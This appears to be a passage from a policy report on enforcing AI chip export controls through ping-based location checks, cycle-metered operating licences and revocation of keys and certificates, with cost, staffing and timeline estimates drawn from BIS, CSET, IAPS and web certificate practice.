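The best evidence on how dense a landmark network must be comes from tests in Europe and the United States. According to the implementation outline, *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2022) located machines in Europe to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks sampled from a network of 3,500 nodes. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

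Renting 80 servers might not reproduce the European result, because Kohls and Diaz could draw on 3,500 nodes. If they measured different targets from different samples of those nodes, an operator would need access to many more than 80. Europe covers about 10 million square kilometres and the contiguous United States about 8 million, so the American test used roughly seven times as many landmarks per square kilometre, with no clear gain. The method and the quality of local connections evidently matter as much as the number of landmarks. Later work by Shinyoung Cho and colleagues (2024) suggests that choosing landmarks carefully can reduce the number needed.

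Elsewhere the outline describes the European accuracy figure, under 100 kilometres, as a *median* error, so half the estimates could be further off. That accuracy is good enough for Singapore, but at a site 150 kilometres from a border it would leave the locations of too many chips in doubt.

Location estimates can be more accurate under better conditions. The IAPS report cites algorithms with a median error below 10 kilometres, given excellent landmark coverage. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal covers that distance and back in 0.32 milliseconds, so in practice the landmark would have to be in the same metropolitan area as the chip.

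The European and American tests don't show how accurate location checks would be in Vietnam, Malaysia or the Gulf, where there may be fewer internet exchanges and less direct routing. The outline says that accuracy in the permitted countries "requires empirical validation". It also says that routing will probably be worst in China, behind the national firewall, but that matters less because the aim is to confirm that chips are still where they are allowed to be.

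Before committing to a network, an operator can do this validation cheaply by renting a few servers in each country for a month, calibrating with most of them and using the rest as stand-ins for chips. The share of stand-ins that pass the physical test is a direct estimate of the share of honest sites that will pass. If too few pass, the operator can add landmarks and try again. It should then repeat the trial with real AI chips, because a trial with ordinary servers doesn't measure the signing delay.

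### Days and months

Most of the technical steps take hours or days, but contracts, security testing and waiting for customers take months. All the allowances below are assumptions for a first region of a few countries.

| Step | What takes days | What takes months | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site selection | Test pings from candidate servers | Finding hosts with direct links to customers' providers | 1–2 months |
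| Rental or installation | Renting cloud servers | Buying, shipping and installing owned machines | Days to 4 months |
| Proof of location | A visit to each building | Agreeing contracts that name the building | Within installation |
| Software and clocks | Installing certificates | Writing the service and testing its security | 3–6 months |
| Calibration | The first curve | Learning how much delays vary | 1–2 months |
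| Customers' firewalls | Changing a rule | Reaching every customer and getting approval | 1–6 months |
| Trial with repeated readings | One round of readings | Resolving the first disputed cases | 2–3 months |

In the fast case the operator rents everything, and software is the slowest early task. The critical path is software, calibration and trial:

3 + 1 + 2 = 6 months.

In the slow case it installs its own machines and can't give customers the addresses until they are running. Site selection, installation, firewalls and trial then follow each other:

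2 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 15 months.

Nvidia's general release came five months after the first report of private demonstrations. That is not much shorter than the fast case, and Nvidia started with a working prototype. Under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, a proposed rule published on its deadline would precede the requirement by at most 95 days. A new landmark operator could not be ready in that time unless it started before the rule was proposed. Exporters would have to rely on audits or an existing service at first.

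### What the million-dollar estimate leaves out

The IAPS report estimated in 2024 that setting up a delay-based, software-only scheme on existing chips and running it for several years would probably cost under $1 million. This figure includes maintenance, although Transformer treated it as the cost of a firmware update. The report leaves the design of a landmark map to later work, so its estimate isn't for a network covering any particular set of countries.

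A million dollars over three years is a believable estimate for servers. A hundred small rented servers at $100 a month each cost $120,000 a year, or $360,000 over three years. But a million dollars over three years is only about $333,000 a year, which would pay for 1.4 people and no servers at the average of $240,000 per person that CBO used for BIS. That is enough to keep a demonstration running, but not a service that hundreds of companies depend on to stay within the law.

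Disputes alone could take up more than that. If one in ten of 500 sites fails to clear each year for innocent reasons, and an engineer needs five days to investigate and document each case, the work would take 250 working days, just over one person's year. If half the sites failed, as the IAPS trials with the stricter limit suggest is possible, it would need nearly six people.

The next table adds these items up. Every number of servers and staff is an assumption, and each person costs CBO's average.

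| Yearly cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | 100 at $100 a month: $0.12 million | 300 at $400 a month: $1.44 million |
| Network and software engineers | 3 people: $0.72 million | 6 people: $1.44 million |
| Customer support | 2 people: $0.48 million | 6 people: $1.44 million |
| Disputed readings | 1 person: $0.24 million | 6 people: $1.44 million |
| Total | $1.56 million | $5.76 million |

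Writing and testing the software might add $0.5 million to $2 million at the start. The three-year total would then be about $5 million to $19 million, at least five times the IAPS figure. The yearly range overlaps with the $2.5 million to $12.5 million that CSIS gave for running a landmark network. Even the high case of $5.76 million a year is small compared with the trade the network would monitor, since that sum would buy only a few hundred advanced AI chips. The IAPS estimate is misleading for someone planning a budget, but its main conclusion, that the method is cheap, still holds.

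### Pinging compared with inspections

The choice of method depends on how many smuggled chips it finds as well as its price. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods on both, and Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They first asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based verification and physical inspections met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory tools and the other forms of geolocation all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

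The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of both methods in each one and the number of diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Pinging detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

This shows that pinging is the more cost-effective method, though not always the cheapest. A handful of inspections costs less than a landmark network but also finds less. No choice of values within the ranges tested reversed the ranking, but all the scenarios share the same model, so running many of them can't correct an error in its structure. It is also important to check how the model treats a diverted chip that never connects. If the model counts silence as detection, the result depends on someone having time to investigate silent chips, and that work has its own cost.

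The model also measures detection rather than deterrence. Feldgoise said location checks would make smuggling more expensive and might discourage some of it, but that the size of the effect is unknowable. He also said pinging has serious limitations. The summary on CSET's *export controls* topic page therefore recommends combining a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections.

### Chips that don't answer

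A chip in a warehouse or a shipping container has no power and can't respond to a landmark server. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities hid location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. A tracker works in transit, when a landmark server can't locate the chip, but it is hidden in the packaging or the server, so a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind. Trackers are also better suited to a few suspicious shipments than to every export.

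Some data centres are deliberately isolated from the internet. For these, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the bill's option of periodic on-site audits. An owner could also allow a brief connection at agreed times, but a site that handles secret work may refuse. The operator should record such sites as exempt from pinging when they enrol, so that their missing replies don't fill the daily list of failures.

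A connected chip can stop responding for many innocent reasons. Staff may have switched off a rack for repairs, or changed a firewall and forgotten to keep the rule that allows landmark traffic. If each of 500 sites is unreachable on 1% of days, about five will be unreachable on an average day even if no one has done anything wrong. If an operator reported every one of them to BIS, BIS would soon start ignoring its reports.

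But a competent smuggler who has taken a chip to China would also stop it from responding to landmarks, so the service will rarely detect a chip replying from the wrong country. It will mostly confirm the locations of chips that haven't been smuggled, so that officials can concentrate on a much shorter list of the rest.

Looking at which chips stop replying together can shorten that list further. If all the customers of one internet provider stop replying at the same moment, the fault is probably in the network or at the landmark. If a whole data centre stops, it may have lost power, which a phone call can confirm. When 64 chips stop replying while others in the same hall continue, a general network failure is unlikely. The owner may have moved them, sold them or switched them off, and should be able to say which. The operator could allow a week for an explanation and then ask for the chips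 to be switched on and pinged. Chips that miss the registry's date for first contact deserve attention sooner, because they may never have arrived.

Even a prompt reply doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A landmark operator would see the same location in both cases. The outline leaves remote use of chips in permitted countries to other controls.

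## Setting up a licensing body

A landmark service can only report a missing chip, whereas a licensing body can disable it by not renewing its operating licence. Signing renewals takes almost no effort, but deciding who should get them requires case officers, published rules and an accurate registry of chips. Setting these up would probably take 10 to 24 months, and running the body would cost perhaps $7 million to $38 million a year. Both ranges are based on assumptions, because nobody has run a body like this.

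### How a chip enforces its licence

In Petrie's design, the licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file, and the chip then goes through four steps:

1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key in its firmware.
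3. It records the number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter runs down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

A licence for *C* cycles on a chip that runs at *f* cycles a second lasts

*T* = *C* / *f*.

Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second. A 30-day licence would therefore need nearly four times as many cycles.

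When a chip loses power, it also loses whatever was left of its current licence, so it needs a new one after every restart. Petrie's most secure way to record used licences is to burn them into spare fuse memory, which can't be rewritten, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, monthly renewal over five years would use 60, leaving enough for eight restarts a year. Weekly renewal would use all 100 in less than two years.

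A computation budget could count operations or memory transfers, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) includes a variant in which the owner needs a current licence only for computations of a certain size. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) puts the check in a dedicated security module, which would also block a chip with out-of-date firmware.

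Representative Bill Foster prefers licences that expire on a set date. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk he gave soon after the first Chip Security Act was introduced, he described a licence that lasts six months. Each time the chip starts, it compares the expiry date with a trusted timer, which he said Nvidia's GPU modules already contain. The chip also needs to check the date while it is running, because otherwise an owner who never restarted the machine could use it long after the licence expired. Foster himself said he couldn't tell from Nvidia's public documents whether a debug mode can bypass secure boot, the feature that stops a chip from loading unapproved firmware.

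No company has publicly shown an AI chip on the market that stops working until an outside regulator signs a new licence, but there are partial precedents. CNAS notes that hardware operating licences already exist in some commercial settings, and Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines slows down when it can't obtain a licence. In 2021 Nvidia also sold gaming cards designed to run slowly when mining cryptocurrency. Within weeks of the first card's release, the company accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler than the mining limit, because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. He roughly estimated that a prototype would take three months and a more robust version six.

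### Foster's planned bill

Foster intends to introduce a bill early in 2027 that would require a valid licence to run an advanced chip, according to Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. Infobae reports the same plan, but both outlets relied on MIT Technology Review, so they count as one source. In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that Foster already wanted to stop unlicensed chips from booting and would work out the details with chipmakers.

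Foster has not published the bill's text, so it is unclear which chips it would cover or who would issue the licences. The bill may also take a long time to pass. The Chip Security Act has taken 19 months from its introduction to get close to being included in the defence bill. At the same pace, a bill introduced in January 2027 would reach that point in August 2028, though this estimate is based on a single case.

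His talk suggests he wants more than a way to disable smuggled chips. He proposed giving a key to each of six countries that control parts of the chip supply chain and letting any four of them issue a licence. Renewal would also be a chance to press owners who had stopped reporting what they do with large groups of chips. To deter smuggling, the licensing body's case officers have to establish who holds the chips and where. Enforcing reporting on AI development would also require them to judge whether an owner's account of its computing is complete, which takes longer and calls for different expertise.

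### Signing and deciding

If a million chips renew every 30 days, the body has to sign

1,000,000 / (30 × 86,400) ≈ 0.4 licences a second.

At an assumed and modest rate of 100 signatures a second, a hardware security module would sign the month's licences in under three hours. Delivery is also easy. Petrie suggested that the regulator sign the licences and the chip maker distribute them from its existing servers. Owners of isolated machines could apply through a website or by email.

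The number of case officers depends on the owners rather than the chips:

staff = *L* × *n* × (*h* + *p* × *g*) / 1,600,

where *L* is the number of licensed owners, *n* the full reviews each one gets in a year, *h* the hours per review, *p* the share of reviews that lead to an appeal and *g* the hours per appeal. One person works about 1,600 hours a year. All the inputs below are assumptions, and the costs use CBO's average for BIS staff.

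| Owners | Full reviews a year | Hours per review | Appeals | Case officers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 40 | 2%, 100 hours each | 13 | $3.2 million |
| 500 | 12 | 40 | 2%, 100 hours each | 158 | $37.8 million |
| 2,000 | 1 | 80 | 5%, 200 hours each | 113 | $27.0 million |

Reviewing every owner in full at each monthly renewal would take twelve times as many staff as reviewing them once a year, and would probably find little, since an owner's circumstances rarely change in a month. It makes more sense to review each owner yearly and renew automatically in between, unless someone has flagged a problem. If 5% of 6,000 automatic renewals a year needed four hours' attention each, the extra work would take less than one full-time employee.

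Forty hours per review is a guess, but existing export licence applications show what the work involves. Since January 2026, a company that wants to sell H200-class chips to China has had to certify, among other things, that the buyer screens its customers, that no banned user will have remote access and that an independent US laboratory has tested each shipment, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operating licence wouldn't need a laboratory test, but someone would still have to read the customer records and compare them with sanctions lists.

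### What BIS's record suggests

BIS handled 37,943 export licence applications in fiscal year 2023, refused 2% of them and took 38 days on average, according to figures Reuters published in August 2025. Five hundred reviews a year would add just over 1% to that caseload, though the average chip case is probably harder than the average export case. The refusal rate also somewhat supports the low assumption for appeals, which is the number there would be if every refused owner appealed.

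BIS's average of 38 days per decision is longer than a monthly licence lasts. If each renewal had to wait that long, most chips would stop working before their owners got an answer. The average can also get much longer. Reuters reported in the same article that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years.

The same officers will have more work. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for several countries that import many AI chips. Congressional leaders have also agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, according to Eastland. The AI Overwatch Act would require licences for exports and transfers of certain chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that it would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. If an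 operating licence depended on the chips' export licence, delays in export licensing would delay the operating licence too.

BIS is already running something close to a test. Under the November rule, a chip already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if its use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The trigger is renting more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, put that amount at roughly 200 top Blackwell chips or 800 H100s.

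Providers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue the service, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The period ends on 17 February 2027. At BIS's average processing time for 2023, a provider would have to apply within the first 52 days to have an answer in time. If BIS misses the date, the provider must stop the service or break the law, but its chips will still run, whereas a late decision on an operating licence would stop the chips.

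### Rules and the registry

The licensing body has to publish several sets of rules before it issues its first licence:

- **Eligibility:** who qualifies, which findings justify a refusal, and how many chips an owner may hold before it needs a full review.
- **Proof of ownership:** which company is the licensee and what evidence it must supply.
- **Registry:** what owners must report, who may see it and how they can correct a mistake.
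- **Resale:** what seller and buyer must do before a chip changes hands.
- **Service levels:** how early renewals will arrive and what the body owes an owner when they don't.
- **Emergency renewal:** who may sign during an outage, and for how long.
- **Appeals:** who hears them, by what deadline, and whether the chips keep running in the meantime.

Small owners could be exempt from the full review, but they would still need a licence because their chips would stop working without one. A smuggler could exploit the exemption by splitting a purchase among several new companies, so officers should add up the holdings of companies that share owners or an address.

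Ownership can be hard to prove because one company may own the building, another guard it, a third own the chips and a fourth use them. BIS split its programme for approving foreign data centres in two partly because of this problem, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The simplest rule is to license the company that owns the chips and require it to name the operator and the site.

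CNAS accepted that on-chip mechanisms would need a way to track who owns each chip. A registry entry should hold the chip's serial number and public key, the server it sits in, its owner, operator and site, the export licence that covered it, and its history of transfers and operating licences. Assuming a kilobyte per chip, a million entries would take up about a gigabyte.

The main work is making sure the entries are correct. Makers know the chips' serial numbers and first buyers. Fleet Intelligence can add the chips of the overseas cloud providers that have to use it, and Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News. American-headquartered recipients in five of the countries covered by the November rule must report monthly in return for an exemption from licensing, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).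 Some of these records will conflict. If 2% of a million entries did, and the chips sat eight to a server, staff would have to trace about 2,500 servers. At two hours each, that would take three people a year.

Petrie's licence is tied to a chip rather than to its owner, so anyone who buys the chip second-hand also gets whatever allowance is left, including any spare licences in its memory. Under Foster's six-month term, a buyer the body would have refused could run the chip for almost half a year. The resale rules should therefore require the seller to report the sale before delivery, and the body should issue no further licences for that chip until it has approved the buyer.

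### Time and cost to start

Writing the rules and consulting on them might take four to nine months. Staff can build the registry and the body can recruit during that time. Enrolling owners and reviewing them for the first time might take another three to nine months. The body should then spend three to six months on a trial in which a missed renewal raises an alarm but the chip keeps running. That gives

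4 + 3 + 3 = 10 months in the fast case,

9 + 9 + 6 = 24 months in the slow case.

Enrolment will be slowest for chips already in use, because their owners have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment on future purchases, but neither would persuade a smuggler who buys on the black market.

A licensing body needs staff besides its case officers. Keeping one person on a duty desk at all hours, for example, takes five or six people. In the low case, the body would have 13 case officers, six people on the duty desk, four on the registry, four engineers and three lawyers and managers, a total of 30 people costing $7.2 million a year. In the high case, it would have 113 case officers and might need 11 people on the duty desk, 12 on the registry, 10 engineers and 14 lawyers and managers, a total of 160 people costing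 $38.4 million a year.

BIS took 15 months to go from proposing the original version of its Validated End User (VEU) programme to approving the first companies. The programme lets approved foreign companies receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS proposed it in July 2006, published the final rule in June 2007 and approved the first five companies four months later, in October. However, BIS already had the officers, and five companies is a small intake.

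The data-centre version, which opened on 2 October 2024, is less encouraging. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* called the application process considerable. Applicants had to supply a customer list and a detailed cybersecurity plan, and approved sites had to accept inspections, according to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*. BIS redesigned the programme in January 2025 and abolished it in November 2026, as Holland & Knight reported. There seems to be no public record of an approved data centre, so the time from rule to first approval can't be measured. The programme does show that a licensing scheme can be abolished while applicants are still preparing for it.

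California's cannabis regulators started with much less. The governor signed the law creating a licensing bureau in October 2015, and the first licences took effect on 1 January 2018, almost 27 months later. In November 2016, voters added recreational sales to the regulators' work. The governor proposed a little over $50 million for the first year of licensing, though that covered several agencies and included tax collection. The dates suggest 24 months is a realistic slow case for a chip authority rather than a pessimistic one.

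California opened its legal cannabis market on time by issuing temporary licences after a light check. The state's power to extend them ended at the end of 2018. In the spring of 2019, thousands of growers' temporary licences expired while their applications for full ones were still pending.

### When renewals are late

Suppose a million chips hold 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, and each renewal arrives on the day the old licence ends. About 33,000 chips need a renewal every day. If the licensing body's systems fail for three days, 100,000 chips belonging to lawful owners stop working for an average of a day and a half. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the owners lose $7.2 million, as much as the body costs to run for a year in the low case. If every licence expired on the first of the month, an outage on that day would stop all one million chips.

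Even very rare errors can do damage, because companies train large models on thousands of chips working in step, and one chip halting can interrupt the rest. If each chip had a one in 10,000 chance of missing its monthly renewal, a job on 10,000 chips would have a 63% chance of being interrupted in any given month.

Longer outages can have political causes, such as the 43-day US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. The table compares how several arrangements would cope with a three-day technical failure and a 43-day closure. It also shows the drawback of each arrangement, measured as the longest time a chip could keep running after the body had decided to refuse its next licence.

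| Arrangement | Chips stopped by a 3-day outage | Chips stopped by a 43-day outage | Longest run after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day licence, renewed on expiry | 10% | All | 30 days |
| 30-day licence, renewed 14 days early | None | 97% | 44 days |
| 30-day licence, with two spares in memory | None | None | 90 days |
| Six-month licence, renewed on expiry | 2% | 23% | 183 days |
| Six-month licence, renewed 14 days early | None | 16% | 197 days |

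A 14-day grace period after expiry would give the same results as renewing 14 days early but, unlike early renewal, would require a change to the chip's design.

Monthly licences with two spares work better than six-month licences because no chips stop during the long closure and a refused owner loses the use of the chips in half the time. This assumes that the chips run without a break. In Petrie's design, two restarts in quick succession could use up both spares, so chips that restart often would need either more spares or memory that can save an unfinished allowance. Petrie also warned that owners may stockpile licences. To prevent this, he proposed requiring a signed report from the chip that it has used the old licences before the body issues more.

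Slowing a chip instead of stopping it would let an owner finish urgent work, but a smuggler could also keep using the chip at reduced speed. The FlexHEG variant protects small users better, because a late renewal would interrupt only large computations.

None of this helps if nobody has authority to sign during a government shutdown. The law could exempt the duty desk from shutdowns, or the body could be funded by fees from chip owners, as the US patent office is by its own fees, and keep working from its reserves. A cost of $7.2 million a year spread over a million chips would mean a fee of about $7 a chip.

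## Withdrawing keys, certificates and permissions

Refusing to renew an operating licence is one way to withdraw trust. Another is revocation, a word used for three different decisions: distrusting a key, marking a chip as stolen or diverted, and withdrawing an owner's permission. Each needs different evidence and affects the machine differently. A scheme that handled all three the same way would act too slowly on a stolen key or too hastily against an owner. Writing, staffing and testing a round-the-clock revocation procedure would probably take five to twelve months, though this estimate is based on assumptions.

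### Three decisions

The certificate authority should be able to stop trusting a key within hours, without anyone else's approval. It needs technical evidence, such as the private key appearing online or replies from one chip identity coming from two places. The owner may have done nothing wrong. The chip keeps working, but its signed replies are no longer accepted, so the owner has to enrol it again or accept inspections.

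Marking a chip as diverted implies that somebody broke the law, so that decision belongs to BIS. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed three things that licence holders would have had to report: a chip in the wrong location, a chip with the wrong user, and tampering. Those are sensible grounds for a mark. BIS need not revoke the chip's key at the same time, because the mark already stops anyone from using the key to pass a check. If the key is left unrevoked and the missing chip answers a landmark server again, its valid signature will help to identify it, and the delay in its reply will limit how far from the server it can be.

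Withdrawing an owner's permission affects all of its chips, including those that are where they should be. The evidence for doing so therefore has to concern the owner's conduct, such as selling chips without reporting it or turning inspectors away.

| Decision | Who orders it | Evidence | Effect under a reporting rule | Effect with operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust a key | Certificate authority | Someone has copied the key, or could | Chip runs, but its replies don't count | Chip runs, but needs a fresh certificate before renewal |
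| Mark a chip | BIS | Wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Chip runs; buyers and repairers get a warning | Chip stops when its licence ends |
| Withdraw permission | BIS or the licensing body | The owner's conduct | Chips run; new exports to the owner stop | All the owner's chips stop when their licences end |

A failed location check isn't enough to justify either of the last two decisions. Suppose 1% of a million chips are in the wrong hands, and the location service flags 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 diverted chips and 19,800 properly held ones, so only about 32% of its flags would be right. A missing response is also weak evidence of diversion, because large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, as CSIS noted.

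### What the kill-switch clause rules out

The Chip Security Act would not oblige Commerce to require kill switches, but its wording is weaker than a ban. Under the June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. That clause does not settle whether Commerce could require one under another law, and it is in a list that also preserves the department's other export-control powers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the act forbids kill switches. A chip maker could fairly argue that Congress meant it to, but a court might have to settle the question. The Action Fund also says that a chip with ping-based verification would keep working even if someone moved it, which is right, since timing a reply gives nobody control over the hardware.

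CSIS described the 2025 bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip "without due process", which would imply that disabling one after a hearing was acceptable. The June clause does not include that condition. By contrast, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the original Senate bill would in effect require manufacturers to install a kill switch, because it ordered a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. Ordering a study would not have required manufacturers to install anything, and the later House drafts dropped the study.

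Under the act, revocation would have only legal and informational effects. BIS could refuse the exporter's next licence, warn buyers and penalise those responsible. Shao (2026), in a law journal note, criticised the act for lacking enforcement mechanisms. The June text does treat a breach as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which carries criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Such penalties matter much less to a smuggler who already has the chips running in China than to a company that needs American suppliers.

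If Commerce chose to require reports of failed checks, it would have to allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism first, and say in its rule how long that is.

### How a revocation reaches the people who check

Revoking a certificate has no effect until whoever checks the chip's signature learns of it. The simplest way to inform them is a revocation list. The authority adds the certificate's serial number to the list, then signs, dates and publishes the list. Landmark operators and auditors download each new edition and reject any certificate on it.

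Website certificates work this way, under rules that certificate authorities and browser makers agree on in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. The August 2026 review draft of those rules (CA/Browser Forum, 2026) gives an authority 24 hours after recording a revocation to publish a new list, and requires it to keep the entry on the list until the certificate expires. A chip's certificate may last as long as the chip, so a chip list would keep growing, but its size would not be an obstacle. At an assumed 40 bytes per entry, 100,000 revoked chips would take up four megabytes.

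In an online status check, the checker sends one certificate's serial number to the authority's server, which returns a signed answer that expires after a set time. Nvidia's attestation already includes such a check. On the web, an answer can stay valid for up to ten days, so a revoked certificate may still appear valid more than a week later. The checker also has to decide what to do when the server doesn't respond. Browsers that make these checks have usually accepted the certificate anyway, which lets an attacker defeat a revocation by blocking the server. A landmark operator can be stricter and leave the chip's status undecided, because the chip keeps running in the meantime.

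An authority that issues short-lived certificates can withdraw trust from a key by not renewing its certificate, without having to announce anything. Web certificates that last no more than about a week are exempt from the duty to revoke, and the maximum life of ordinary ones will fall from 398 days to 47 by 2029, according to Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates* (2025). A chip regulator that kept its certificates in the registry could sign new ones every week for the device keys it still trusted, without touching the chips.

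Firmware can enforce a revocation on the chip itself. The maker gives each release a security version number. When the chip starts, it compares that number with a minimum recorded in its fuses and refuses to load any release below the minimum. Once a new release is running, the maker's software burns another fuse to raise the minimum. Nobody can lower it afterwards, so an owner can't go back to a version with a known flaw. But this works only if the owner installs the new release, which a smuggler won't do, so landmark operators should also reject replies from chips that attest old firmware. The maker should wait a few weeks before burning the fuse, in case the new release is faulty.

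### Recovering from a flaw in attestation

Sometimes the fault lies in the attestation system, and thousands of honest machines lose their credibility at once. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Intel has a standard process for such cases:

1. Intel corrects the processor's low-level code and sends the correction to server makers.
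2. They test it and package it as a firmware update.
3. Owners install the update and restart their machines.
4. Each updated processor gets an attestation key and certificate tied to the new version.
5. Intel changes its reference data so that machines without the update show up as out of date, and each customer decides whether to go on trusting them.

Intel offers customers the new reference data either when it discloses the flaw or some weeks later, so that owners have time to update. Nvidia could do much the same by withdrawing the reference values for a flawed version of its firmware. If it did this on the day it disclosed the flaw, every honest owner who hadn't yet updated would fail the regulator's check. The regulator and Nvidia should therefore agree beforehand how long owners get to update.

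An update can't secure a chip again once someone has extracted the secret from which it derives its keys. AMD designed its server processors so that old firmware could not compute the key for a newer version. In 2021 researchers disturbed the processors' voltage, extracted these secrets and computed valid keys for any firmware version. A regulator can only distrust such a chip's key permanently and send inspectors.

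### How long a refused chip keeps running

Operating licences are harder to revoke because the chip itself has to receive the revocation, and its owner can disconnect it. A designer could make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a message confirming that its licence had not been revoked, but each message would in effect be a short licence. How quickly a revocation takes effect therefore depends on how long the licence lasts.

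With 30-day licences and no other channel, a refused chip runs for up to 30 days. With one-day licences it runs for a day at most, but a two-day outage at the licensing body stops every chip in the scheme. If a licence lasts *L* days and each renewal arrives *e* days early, a refused chip runs for between *e* and *L* + *e* days, and an outage of *o* days stops this share of chips:

(*o* − *e*) / *L*,

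with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. Any reserve that keeps honest chips running for two days will do the same for a refused one.

The table applies this to a million chips and a two-day outage, at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier.

| Licence | Renewal | Longest run after a refusal | Chips that stop | Owners' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | On expiry | 1 day | All | $72 million |
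| Seven days | On expiry | 7 days | 29% | $14 million |
| 30 days | On expiry | 30 days | 7% | $3 million |
| One day | Two days early | 3 days | None | None |
| 30 days | Two days early | 32 days | None | None |

Replacing 30-day licences with one-day licences, both renewed on expiry, would cut the average time a refused chip keeps running from 15 days to half a day. That would deny its holder about $700 worth of computing. But one two-day outage a year would cost honest owners an extra $69 million. To deny computing worth that much, the body would have to refuse about 99,000 chips a year, roughly 70% of the 140,000 that smugglers took to China in 2024, according to an estimate that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites. A government may put a higher value on denying computing to a foreign military, but faster withdrawal is expensive when there is no reserve.

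The hardware may not support one-day licences with two spares, which look best in the table. In Petrie's design, a chip with 100 spare fuse bits would use them all in 100 days with one-day licences. A practical compromise is to give most owners 30-day licences and owners under investigation seven-day ones. That shortens the delay in stopping the chips most likely to need it, and nobody loses the use of a machine on suspicion alone.

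### What happens on the web

Certificate authorities routinely revoke web certificates and must meet fixed deadlines. They have 24 hours if someone else has obtained the private key, the customer asks, or the check of who controls the website was unreliable. They should act within 24 hours, but may take up to five days, if a customer has misused a certificate or broken its agreement, or if the certificate contains a mistake. They have seven days to revoke the certificate of a subordinate authority, which may have signed thousands of others.

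Before 2018, a single 24-hour limit covered all 15 grounds for revocation. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) introduced a five-day limit because the 24-hour limit could harm customers who had no time to replace a certificate, even when there was no immediate threat.

In July 2024, DigiCert discovered that it had left out an underscore in one of its checks of who controlled a website. The mistake affected about 0.4% of the relevant checks, or 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. The rules required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours, even though there was no sign of theft.

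According to DigiCert's incident report (Rowley 2024), the company told customers on the evening of 29 July that it would revoke the certificates within a day. Many didn't see the notice in time, and some took the email for a phishing attempt. One customer, Alegeus Technologies, went to court and obtained a temporary restraining order before the 24 hours were up. Some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates without interrupting essential services (DigiCert 2024). DigiCert tried to separate the exceptional cases from the rest, but reviewing them overwhelmed its staff, and it extended the deadline to five days for everyone. It revoked the last of the web certificates on 3 August.

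An outside count suggests that most websites replaced their certificates in time. Calvano (2024), in *Third Parties and Certificate Revocations*, checked 13,823 affected site addresses. About 78.5% had a replacement before the first deadline, and another 5.3% had one by the end of the extension. But 9.3% still had no replacement when DigiCert revoked their certificates, and most of those were still using the revoked ones when he checked. DigiCert, however, reported that most customers could not replace their certificates in time. Calvano counted site addresses rather than customers, and a few large customers with automated systems may account for many of those addresses.

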